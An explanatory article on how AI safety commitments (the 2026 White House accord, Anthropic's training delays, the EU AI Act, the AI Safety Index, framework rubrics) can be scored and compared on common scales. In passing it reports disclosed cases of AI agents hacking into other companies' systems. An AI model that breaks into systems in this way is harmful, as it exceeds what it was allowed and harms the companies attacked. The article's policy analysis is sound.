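# Comparing different AI safety commitments on a common scale

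## What is compared when AI safety commitments are compared

An AI safety commitment is a stated undertaking by a company or a state to do or refrain from something for the sake of AI safety, which here means keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some commitments are voluntary, such as a company's published policy on when it will hold back a model, while others are law. Most concern frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, which only a few companies can afford to build.

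AI safety commitments differ greatly in kind. One company hires an auditor, another postpones a training run, and a legislature sets a fine. Judging which commitment is greater requires a common scale, which is a single measure, such as a grade, a number of weeks or a sum of money, that can be applied to all of them. No such scale is generally accepted, and the events of autumn 2026 made the lack of one hard to ignore.

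### Commitments without a common unit

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Other executives, including the heads of Microsoft and AMD, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

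The core of the accord is four "layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
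2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of all these people.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and left open the possibility that lawmakers would one day codify the four steps.

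Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two steps of a different sort in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model by at least six weeks, and would try out a 14-day wait before letting new models help build their successors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if the safety work has not progressed enough by January.

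OpenAI had by then already stopped work for a time. In September, OpenAI wrote in a statement on limits to superintelligence, it "paused training and evaluation of our most capable models" to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". The company gave no length for that pause and no figure for the cost. (In mid-August Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, had reported a two-week training pause at OpenAI after a hacking incident. OpenAI's statement does not explain how the two relate.)

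Some companies also have legal duties in addition to these voluntary measures. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a company that fails in these duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

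| Commitment | What an observer could count | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Layers in place, out of four | No formal penalty |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Weeks without pretraining (at least six) | No formal penalty |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Days before a new model helps build its successor (14) | No formal penalty |
| OpenAI's September pause | Days without training (length unpublished) | Nothing to breach: OpenAI reported it afterward |
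| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties met | A fine |

The rows cannot be converted into one another. A board committee is not equivalent to any known number of weeks, and a fine that nobody has yet had to pay is not obviously worth more or less than a pause that has already happened.

### Promise, strength, compliance and outcome

AI safety commitments are hard to compare partly because a score could measure any of four things: what the party promised, how strongly it bound itself, whether it did what it promised, or whether risk fell as a result.

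The content of the promise is the easiest part to identify. The accord covers monitoring and audits but not the speed of development, which Anthropic's delay addresses.

Strength is harder to compare, even within a single page. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the accord has no legal weight and says companies "should" adopt the four layers. Yet its closing lines, as quoted by The Tribune, include "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The accord could therefore be classed as a recommendation on a strict reading or a pledge on a generous one. Trump called it "morally binding", though Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. Article 55 is plainly stronger, regardless of the merits of its content.

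An older episode shows that a party can rank high on one of the four and low on another. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous models through a series of "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. This ranks high as a promise because it was specific, had a clear trigger, and could be checked by an outsider, but it ranks low in strength because Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it.

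In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" for level 4 from the original commitment. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. A scorer who uses the 2023 text will therefore mark the promise as at least partly broken, while one who uses the policy in force on the day of release may mark it as kept.

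Neither mark shows whether anyone was less safe. Anthropic had put its stricter level 3 safeguards on the model and had judged that level 4 was unnecessary. A competitor that had promised nothing in 2023 would have had a perfect compliance record in 2025. When only compliance is scored, the surest way to do well is to promise little. Such scoring also gives OpenAI no credit for its September pause. By its own account OpenAI was worse off for pausing, but it does not appear to have committed to doing so beforehand.

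Compliance can also be partial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to the company, and OpenAI later made a similar commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the commitment excellent but judged that the companies had not fully delivered on it: they let evaluators in, but they also had intellectual property to protect. A scorer has to decide whether to count such a commitment as kept, half kept or broken, and that choice will affect the result.

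Most people ultimately care about outcomes, which are the hardest of the four to observe. The accord commits companies to keep their models from hacking into systems, and Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. If such reports stop in 2027, the cause might be the audits, the pauses, or an unrelated improvement in training. Companies might also have become slower to disclose.

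Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. Lax controls would therefore pass if they worked as the company meant them to. The audit tests compliance, and passing it is evidence about outcomes only if the controls were good to begin with.

Anthropic's six-week delay raises the same problem. WPXI reports that shortly before Amodei announced it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic could observe the full delay and still reach dangerous capabilities sooner than people expected in 2025.

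### Reasons for wanting a common scale

Companies can be compared without a scale. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) charts five developers' positions on public regulation under three headings, without scores. Under the heading of pacing, Anthropic favors a new agency with power to block a model's release, Google would have developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and Meta rejects the premise of review before release. A reader can see at once that these positions differ and, on this heading, roughly which is strictest.

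The chart cannot provide an overall ranking. Meta is the least restrictive of the five on pacing, but it is also the only one that explicitly calls for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents. Whether that makes up for its position on pacing depends on how much each heading matters, which Pielemeier and colleagues sensibly do not try to judge.

Several groups want more than this, including the companies themselves, which want to judge whether others are giving up as much as they are. OpenAI complains of having to make major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and proposes shared standards based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Amodei calls his own six-week concession "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor who wanted to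 match it would have to work out whether that meant six weeks of its own, a shorter delay of a larger model, or something that involves no delay.

Outsiders want to hold the parties to account. Because the accord has no enforcement, the pressure on signatories to keep their promises comes mainly from public judgment, and the public can judge only what it can read and compare. Some critics doubt that this helps much. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, quoted in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks. If Pascal is right, a scale that covers only voluntary promises compares the wrong things, but one that also covers laws would avoid this objection.

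Policymakers also want to know how much the industry is doing in total. Six signatories with four layers each make 24 promised layers, but not all of them are new. NEPM points out that companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them, and Eastland names Anthropic and OpenAI among those that had previously committed to independent evaluators, so at least two of the 24 were old promises. A sensible total would count effort, meaning what each party does beyond what it would have done anyway.

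Finally, buyers, job seekers and voters have a use for comparisons. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which good practice attracts talent and customers and so pushes competitors to copy it. The strategy relies on these people being able to tell good practice from bad. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten respondents preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. A voter with that preference cannot tell from six signatures under identical text which of the six companies does most.

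People compare AI safety commitments for different reasons, so a single score is unlikely to serve them all. A competitor deciding whether to reciprocate wants to know what the other side gives up by making a commitment and whether it is keeping it. A journalist checking on a pledge wants to know whether the developer has kept it. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how likely the model is to cause harm, and may not care what its developer promised or spent.

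### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even a well-chosen score supports only certain statements. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of measurement scales in 1946. It sorts scales by which changes could be made to their numbers without losing any information.

On an *ordinal* scale, only the order matters. Suppose a reviewer grades company A "good", company B "fair" and company C "poor", and writes these as 3, 2 and 1. Writing them as 10, 2 and 1 would record the same judgment. Both codings rank A as safer than B, but A's lead over B equals B's lead over C only in the first, so that equality comes from the choice of numbers and not from the companies. Anyone who averages such grades assumes that the steps between them are equal.

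On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the size of the gaps is also meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary. On an imaginary safety index, A scores 140, B scores 120 and C scores 110. A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C, and this remains true if the publisher subtracts 100 from every score to get 40, 20 and 10. It therefore makes sense to ask how much safer one company is than another, at least relative to some other gap. It doesn't make sense to ask how many times as safe it is, because the subtraction changes the ratio of A's score to C's from about 1.3 to 4 even though the companies haven't changed.

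A *ratio* scale has a true zero, and only the unit is open to choice. Time, money and counts of arithmetic operations are all measured on ratio scales. Anthropic's six-week delay lasts 42 days and its trial wait lasts 14, so the delay is three times as long, whether measured in days or hours.

The delay is three times as long as the wait, but that ratio doesn't measure how much harm each prevents. A two-week check on whether a new model can be trusted to build the next one might prevent more or less harm than a much longer gap before pretraining.

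Claiming that something is "twice as safe" requires a ratio scale of risk itself, and even then the claim needs care. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of some disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, the risk has halved, but the chance of getting through the year unharmed has risen only from 98 percent to 99 percent, an improvement of about 1 percent. Both descriptions are correct, so a company and its critics could each cite the one that suits them.

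Attempts so far to put AI safety commitments on a common scale have used three kinds of measure: scored indicators, physical quantities, and estimates of cost or risk.

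## Scoring a pledge item by item

The most literal way to score a commitment is to break its text into yes/no questions, look for evidence on each one, and count the yeses. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for the commitments that the Biden White House secured from seven AI companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Nobody had set up a system to check whether the companies kept these commitments or to inform the public.

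The text is three pages long and contains eight commitments. The companies promised to test their models by trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks, to protect models from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and sound as AI-made, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to research societal risks, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

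### From wording to score

None of the eight commitments included a test for whether a company had met it. Wang and colleagues therefore split the text into 30 phrases, used each as an indicator, and wrote criteria for meeting it. They refined the criteria whenever scorers disagreed. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators took 480 decisions.

For each decision, the scorers searched the company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, including blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies. They used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find documents they had missed, and they ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic. A company received 1 if its documents showed it had done what the phrase describes, and 0 otherwise.

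The seventh commitment, on societal risks, shows how much judgment goes into this. Its main sentence begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and goes on to list several other good things. Wang and colleagues made four indicators out of it:

| Phrase in the pledge | What earned the point | Companies that earned it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowering trust and safety teams | A named team with documented resources or authority | 2 |
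| Advancing AI safety research | Research, or tools for safeguards and safety testing | 12 |
| Advancing privacy | Work on privacy risks in model outputs or stored user data | 10 |
| Protecting children | Partnerships or tools against child sexual abuse material | 11 |

Google earned all four points. OpenAI earned three. It had a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Adobe got no point for research. It had published work on bias and fairness, which the commitment's title mentions, but the indicator covers "AI safety research" and the scorers did not think fairness work qualified. A different reader could easily have given Adobe the point. The sentence being scored also ends with a promise to "proactively manage the risks of AI", which has no indicator of its own.

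A yes/no indicator also gives a company with a handful of safety papers the same point as one with a large research program. Wang and colleagues accept that this loses information. They preferred narrow yes/no questions because these leave scorers less room for subjective judgment.

Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently scored all 480 pairs, each supplying a source and a quotation, and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion. They call this level of initial agreement "substantial agreement", which seems a little generous because the final scores contain about as many ones as zeros, and two people guessing at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

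### The results at the end of 2024

The scores are out of date because the companies have since replaced the models that the team examined, and some have changed their policies too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

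At the end of 2024, companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (76.7 percent) and Microsoft (73.3 percent). Apple came last with four points (13.3 percent). Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

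One point is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. Anthropic missed a point on security because its policy described tools for managing access without stating that they restricted access to the models themselves. If the scorers had read that policy more generously, the two companies would have tied for first.

The worst result that Wang and colleagues highlight is for "model weight security". Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. According to the paper's abstract, the average score in this category was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

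The detailed results give an average of 22.9 percent instead of 17 percent because they score Palantir differently. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, and the scorers decided that it was not a frontier developer. In the detailed table, they therefore gave it all three security points by default, which leaves ten companies at zero. The paper's headline figure of 17 percent counts Palantir as a zero, but its headline overall average of 53 percent includes Palantir's three default points.

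Under the same default, companies that make no images or sound all received full marks for watermarking. Apple did make images and showed no evidence of marking them, so it received none of the four points. Without an image model, it would have received those four points by default and doubled its total score.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places in the ranking and averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies.

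These are nearly the same pattern, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus the startup Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the September group, so signing early does not seem to have raised scores much by itself. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because the scorers accepted it as evidence for two indicators on information sharing. This accounts for up to 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. Another possible reason is that large model developers publish more technical documents, which the method rewards.

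An earlier check using a different method had similar results. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and rewarding outside reports.

### What a zero means

A zero can mean that the company did nothing, did something inadequate, or did everything without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish. The 23 indicators under the other seven cover actions that companies promised to take but did not promise to document.

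IBM sells security services to clients, including ones for detecting insider threats (employees who might steal or leak things). The scorers still gave it zero for insider threat detection because it did not clearly state that it used such practices when training its own models. Nothing IBM had published showed whether it did, although it would be strange for a company to sell this service and not use it.

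Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the companies publicized their commitments and say they favor transparency, so it is reasonable to judge them on the public record. They add that using only company documents gives each company control over its own score, since it can change a zero by publishing the missing evidence. They concede that full disclosure about security could help thieves, but point out that each security point was earned by at least one company, which suggests that others could disclose more without harm.

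That last argument is convincing for indicators that cover only whether a measure exists. A company that announces an insider threat program reveals very little that would help a thief. The argument would be weaker if the indicators covered how the program works, and a scorer would need those details to judge whether the security is any good.

The rule is a fair way to encourage disclosure, but it changes what the number measures. An average of 17 percent for model weight security is much better evidence that outsiders had no way of knowing how well the industry guarded its models than that it guarded them badly.

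The scores could be too high or too low. A company can score zero on an item despite good conduct, but it can also score one despite bad conduct, because the team gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other behavior worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

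### Weights created by the number of indicators

Each indicator is worth one point, so a commitment with more indicators counts for more of the score. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators, or 23 percent of the total. Third-party reporting, the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, has two, or 7 percent. Public reporting counts for three and a half times as much because the White House listed more items under it, and Wang and colleagues offer no argument that it matters that much more.

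The scores of Google and Microsoft show what difference this makes:

| Commitment | Indicators | Google's points | Microsoft's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Societal risk research | 4 | 4 | 3 |
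| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 22 |

Google leads by one point, but Microsoft moves ahead if each of the eight commitments counts equally. This score is the average of the percentages for each commitment. Google's percentages, in the order of the table, are 67, 75, 33, 50, 100, 86, 100 and 67, which average about 72 percent, down from 76.7. Microsoft's average is between 73 and 74 percent, almost unchanged. The lead changes because Google did better on the long list of things to report, while Microsoft did better on the short lists for security and outside reporting.

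Wang and colleagues print these equal-weighted averages at the bottom of a chart but do not discuss the change in order. They report no other test of how the ranking depends on their choices. The choice of weights, at least, does not seem to affect the top and bottom places, since OpenAI is still first and Apple still last when the commitments count equally.

The way the team split the text can matter as much as the weights. On third-party reporting, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". A company that did either kept the promise, but the scorers made each option a separate indicator. Google extended its existing program to cover AI but did not set up a new one, so it received one point out of two. Inflection set up a new program but had no existing one to extend, so it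 could not earn the second point.

Five companies scored 50 percent on this commitment for doing one of the two things. If a scorer read the word "or" to mean that either was enough, all five would get full marks, and the average for the commitment would rise from 34 percent to 50 percent. Google's equal-weighted score would rise to about 78 percent, putting it back ahead of Microsoft.

### Wording that can be checked

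Many of these difficulties began with the pledge itself, so Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that ask for such pledges. A commitment should be precise, stating its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. It should target particular companies or a particular role in the AI supply chain. The public should also be able to verify it, for example through a report that each company publishes six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists every voluntary commitment it has made alongside the actions it has taken, though they do not treat the page as proof that the actions were enough.

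The White House accord of September 2026 does better on some of these tests than on others. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main provisions at length.

The fourth layer is the most precise, since a company either has an independent board committee or doesn't. The first layer is much harder to score because it sets no standard for "robust" controls and gives only examples of the areas they should cover.

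It would also recreate the weighting problem. The first layer covers two things to monitor (capabilities and alignment), in two phases (training and deployment), in at least three areas. A scorer who separated all of these would have 12 indicators before reaching the clause about hacking, while the external audit might add only one or two. The audit would barely affect the total, though it is arguably the most important part for anyone outside the company.

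The accord does better on targeting because it applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", a narrower group than the mixed one that signed in 2023.

The pledge does worst on verification. In the provisions that The Western Journal quotes, the reports go to the board committee, and companies don't have to publish them or have the layers in place by a certain date. The 2023 commitments at least included one on public reporting. Under the method of Wang and colleagues, a company that carried out all four layers perfectly but published nothing would score zero. The signatories could still fix this at their planned meetings by agreeing on what each will publish and when.

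The promise to keep models from hacking into systems would reverse the missing-evidence rule, because the evidence that a company has kept it is mostly an absence of incidents. Outsiders often learn of incidents from the company itself. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed such incidents before the signing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. If such incidents happened again, a scorer who relied on company documents would mark down the companies that disclosed them and give the point to any that didn't.

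### Later scores for the EU code and the Seoul commitments

Nobody appears to have published a comparable company-by-company score for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission accepts following the code as a way to show compliance with the AI Act.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, offers the closest comparison. Of its 39 models, 18 came from organizations that had signed the code. These averaged 27.6, against 26.3 for the rest, and almost all of the difference came from better documentation of how customers may use the models. The signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs. Most of them sell access to their models and need usage policies anyway, so their small advantage may have little to do with the code.

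The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 have received more attention. Sixteen developers signed then, and four joined later. Among other things, they promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of February 2025. This part of the pledge meets most of the recommendations above because it names a document, a date and a public audience.

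The pledge to publish a framework is easy to score. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. This is consistent with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counts twelve companies with published policies.

Companies do worse under stricter scoring. The Midas Project, a group that tracks such promises, checked whether the original sixteen companies had met every part of the pledge. In February 2025 it found that most had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta is also on METR's list of companies with a policy, so it can pass or fail depending on whether the scorer checks that a policy exists or checks what it contains.

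A pledge's contents are hard to capture with yes/no questions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of the published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They found many of the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterward whether it had kept them.

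## Grading companies and their safety frameworks by expert judgement

An alternative to yes/no items is to give experts the evidence and ask them for a grade. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The index's fourth edition came out in July 2026.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute chose nine companies, mainly for the capability of their models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains:

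| Domain | Indicators | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published policies on dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
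| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, lobbying |

Most of the evidence is public. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. It cannot verify what companies report and assumes that their official statements are true. It also leaves out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues gave a score of zero when companies did not disclose such information.

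The indicators are headings for the evidence, and nobody scores them individually. The evidence goes to seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise, and decides how much each indicator within a domain should count.

To keep the reviewers consistent, the institute describes what each letter grade means. For safety frameworks, an A requires clear thresholds, safeguards and strong accountability. A C is for a basic framework without clear thresholds or governance details, and an F means no credible framework. These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could get the same grade.

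The institute converts the letter grades to numbers as American universities do, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
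| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
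| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is the weakest domain, with six failing grades and nothing above a D+. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling the systems they are trying to build. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Those three companies scored higher than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

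The overall letter grades make small differences in score look larger. A company seems to need at least 2.3 for a C+, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table, although the report's text lists it as a C+. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a passing D- by 0.05.

### What reviewers can see that a checklist misses

Meta's written policy on whistleblowers is reasonable and would earn a point on a yes/no item. But the reviewers marked Meta down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other ways. Wang and colleagues' method could not correct for a company's conduct in this way, as Meta's point for protecting children showed.

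Reviewers can also judge whether the parts of a commitment fit together. xAI's framework sets thresholds but has no procedure for how crossing one affects the decision to release a model, so the reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also saw a gap between the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's conduct on policy, which they found largely uncooperative. It would be hard to write a checklist in advance that caught both problems.

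Expert judgement also lets reviewers depart from their own scale. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, so a literal reading of the scale would give them an F for safety frameworks. Both received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. That may be sensible, but it means the "safety frameworks" grade also reflects things other than frameworks.

### Replicability, stability and the spacing of grades

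An outsider can read all the evidence the reviewers saw but cannot reproduce a grade, because each reviewer chose their own weights and the individual marks are secret. Secrecy probably makes it easier for reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but it also hides how much they disagreed, since an A and an F average to 2.0, the same as two Cs. The reviewers did disagree about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

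The choice of reviewers also matters because, as Axios points out, several of them share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel that is strict with everyone would lower all the grades without changing the order, so this objection applies more to the failing marks than to the ranking. The order could still change if the panel favors companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe, and one indicator covers whether they do. Two other indicators record things a careful company could decline to do, which are answering the institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that was one of the institute's own projects.

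Comparisons over time are less reliable than comparisons within one edition. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the July 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, 1.02 in the December 2025 edition, and 0.47 in the July 2026 edition. It went from an F to a D and back within a year, without ever publishing a safety framework. Some of this may reflect real changes at the company, but between the last two editions the institute also added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and a new reviewer, Robert Trager, joined the panel.

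Replacing one reviewer can change a company's overall grade. If four people grade a domain and a new reviewer gives a company an F where their predecessor gave a C, the domain average falls by 0.5 and the overall score by about 0.08. Between December and July, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28.

A steady total can also hide changes in the grades beneath it. Anthropic scored 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 a year later, but its governance grade fell from A- to B while its framework grade rose from C to B-. The framework grade rose even though Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, a move that one reviewer said had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The reviewers may have thought the added detail in Anthropic's newer policies outweighed the loss, but nobody outside the panel can check this without their individual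 grades and weights.

Averaging also treats an ordinal scale as an interval one. Neighboring grades on the American scale are mostly 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. Moving a company from F to D- therefore adds more than twice as much as moving it from C to C+. These gaps come from a convention for grading students, not from a view about risk, although the step from no framework to a poor one may matter more than a small improvement to a decent one.

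### Two rubrics for safety frameworks

A rubric tries to keep expert judgment while making it more orderly, by fixing what graders must consider. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed an early one when only four companies had published frameworks. It has seven criteria, which 21 indicators make more concrete:

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks |
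|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to meet them? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who carry it out have the power to do so? |
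| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine it? |

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and the effort is clearly in proportion to the stakes. A C means that the framework meets the core of the criterion but the effort falls just short of what the stakes require. An F means that almost every part needs work.

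This design separates the content of a promise from the chance that the company will keep it, whereas a single grade combines them. It also shows that the two can conflict. A promise to train no frontier model until someone can formally verify its safety might score very well on credibility and badly on feasibility. A company that promised only what it already does would get the opposite scores.

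Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the grades. Outside researchers could fill in surveys, or they could take part in a Delphi study, in which graders discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then revise their grades. Alternatively, an auditor with access to confidential documents and key staff could do the grading. A Delphi study would reveal disagreements that the AI Safety Index hides by averaging grades, and an audit would depend less on public evidence.

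"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" does not grade any real framework, and the marks in its sample table are illustrative. Its stated limitations are that graders may struggle to tell the six levels apart, that many of the seven criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that the rubric weights the criteria equally although they probably aren't equally important.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has gone much further in applying a rubric. Its first ratings gave companies a mark out of 5, with anything above 4 counting as strong, according to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*. The current version uses percentages and covers only the frameworks, whereas the first drew on all of a company's public documents. The old and new marks therefore aren't comparable.

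Stelling and colleagues published the latest full account of these ratings in December 2025, and SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The study's 65 criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. The criteria come from a risk-management framework that draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

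Scorers choose from seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. A score of 25 percent means the framework partially addresses a criterion and gives little information, while 50 percent means it addresses the criterion moderately, with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the headings between them for the first scoring, and two others reviewed all of it. The main advantage of this method over a confidential panel is that the team published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can find out where the disagreement lies.

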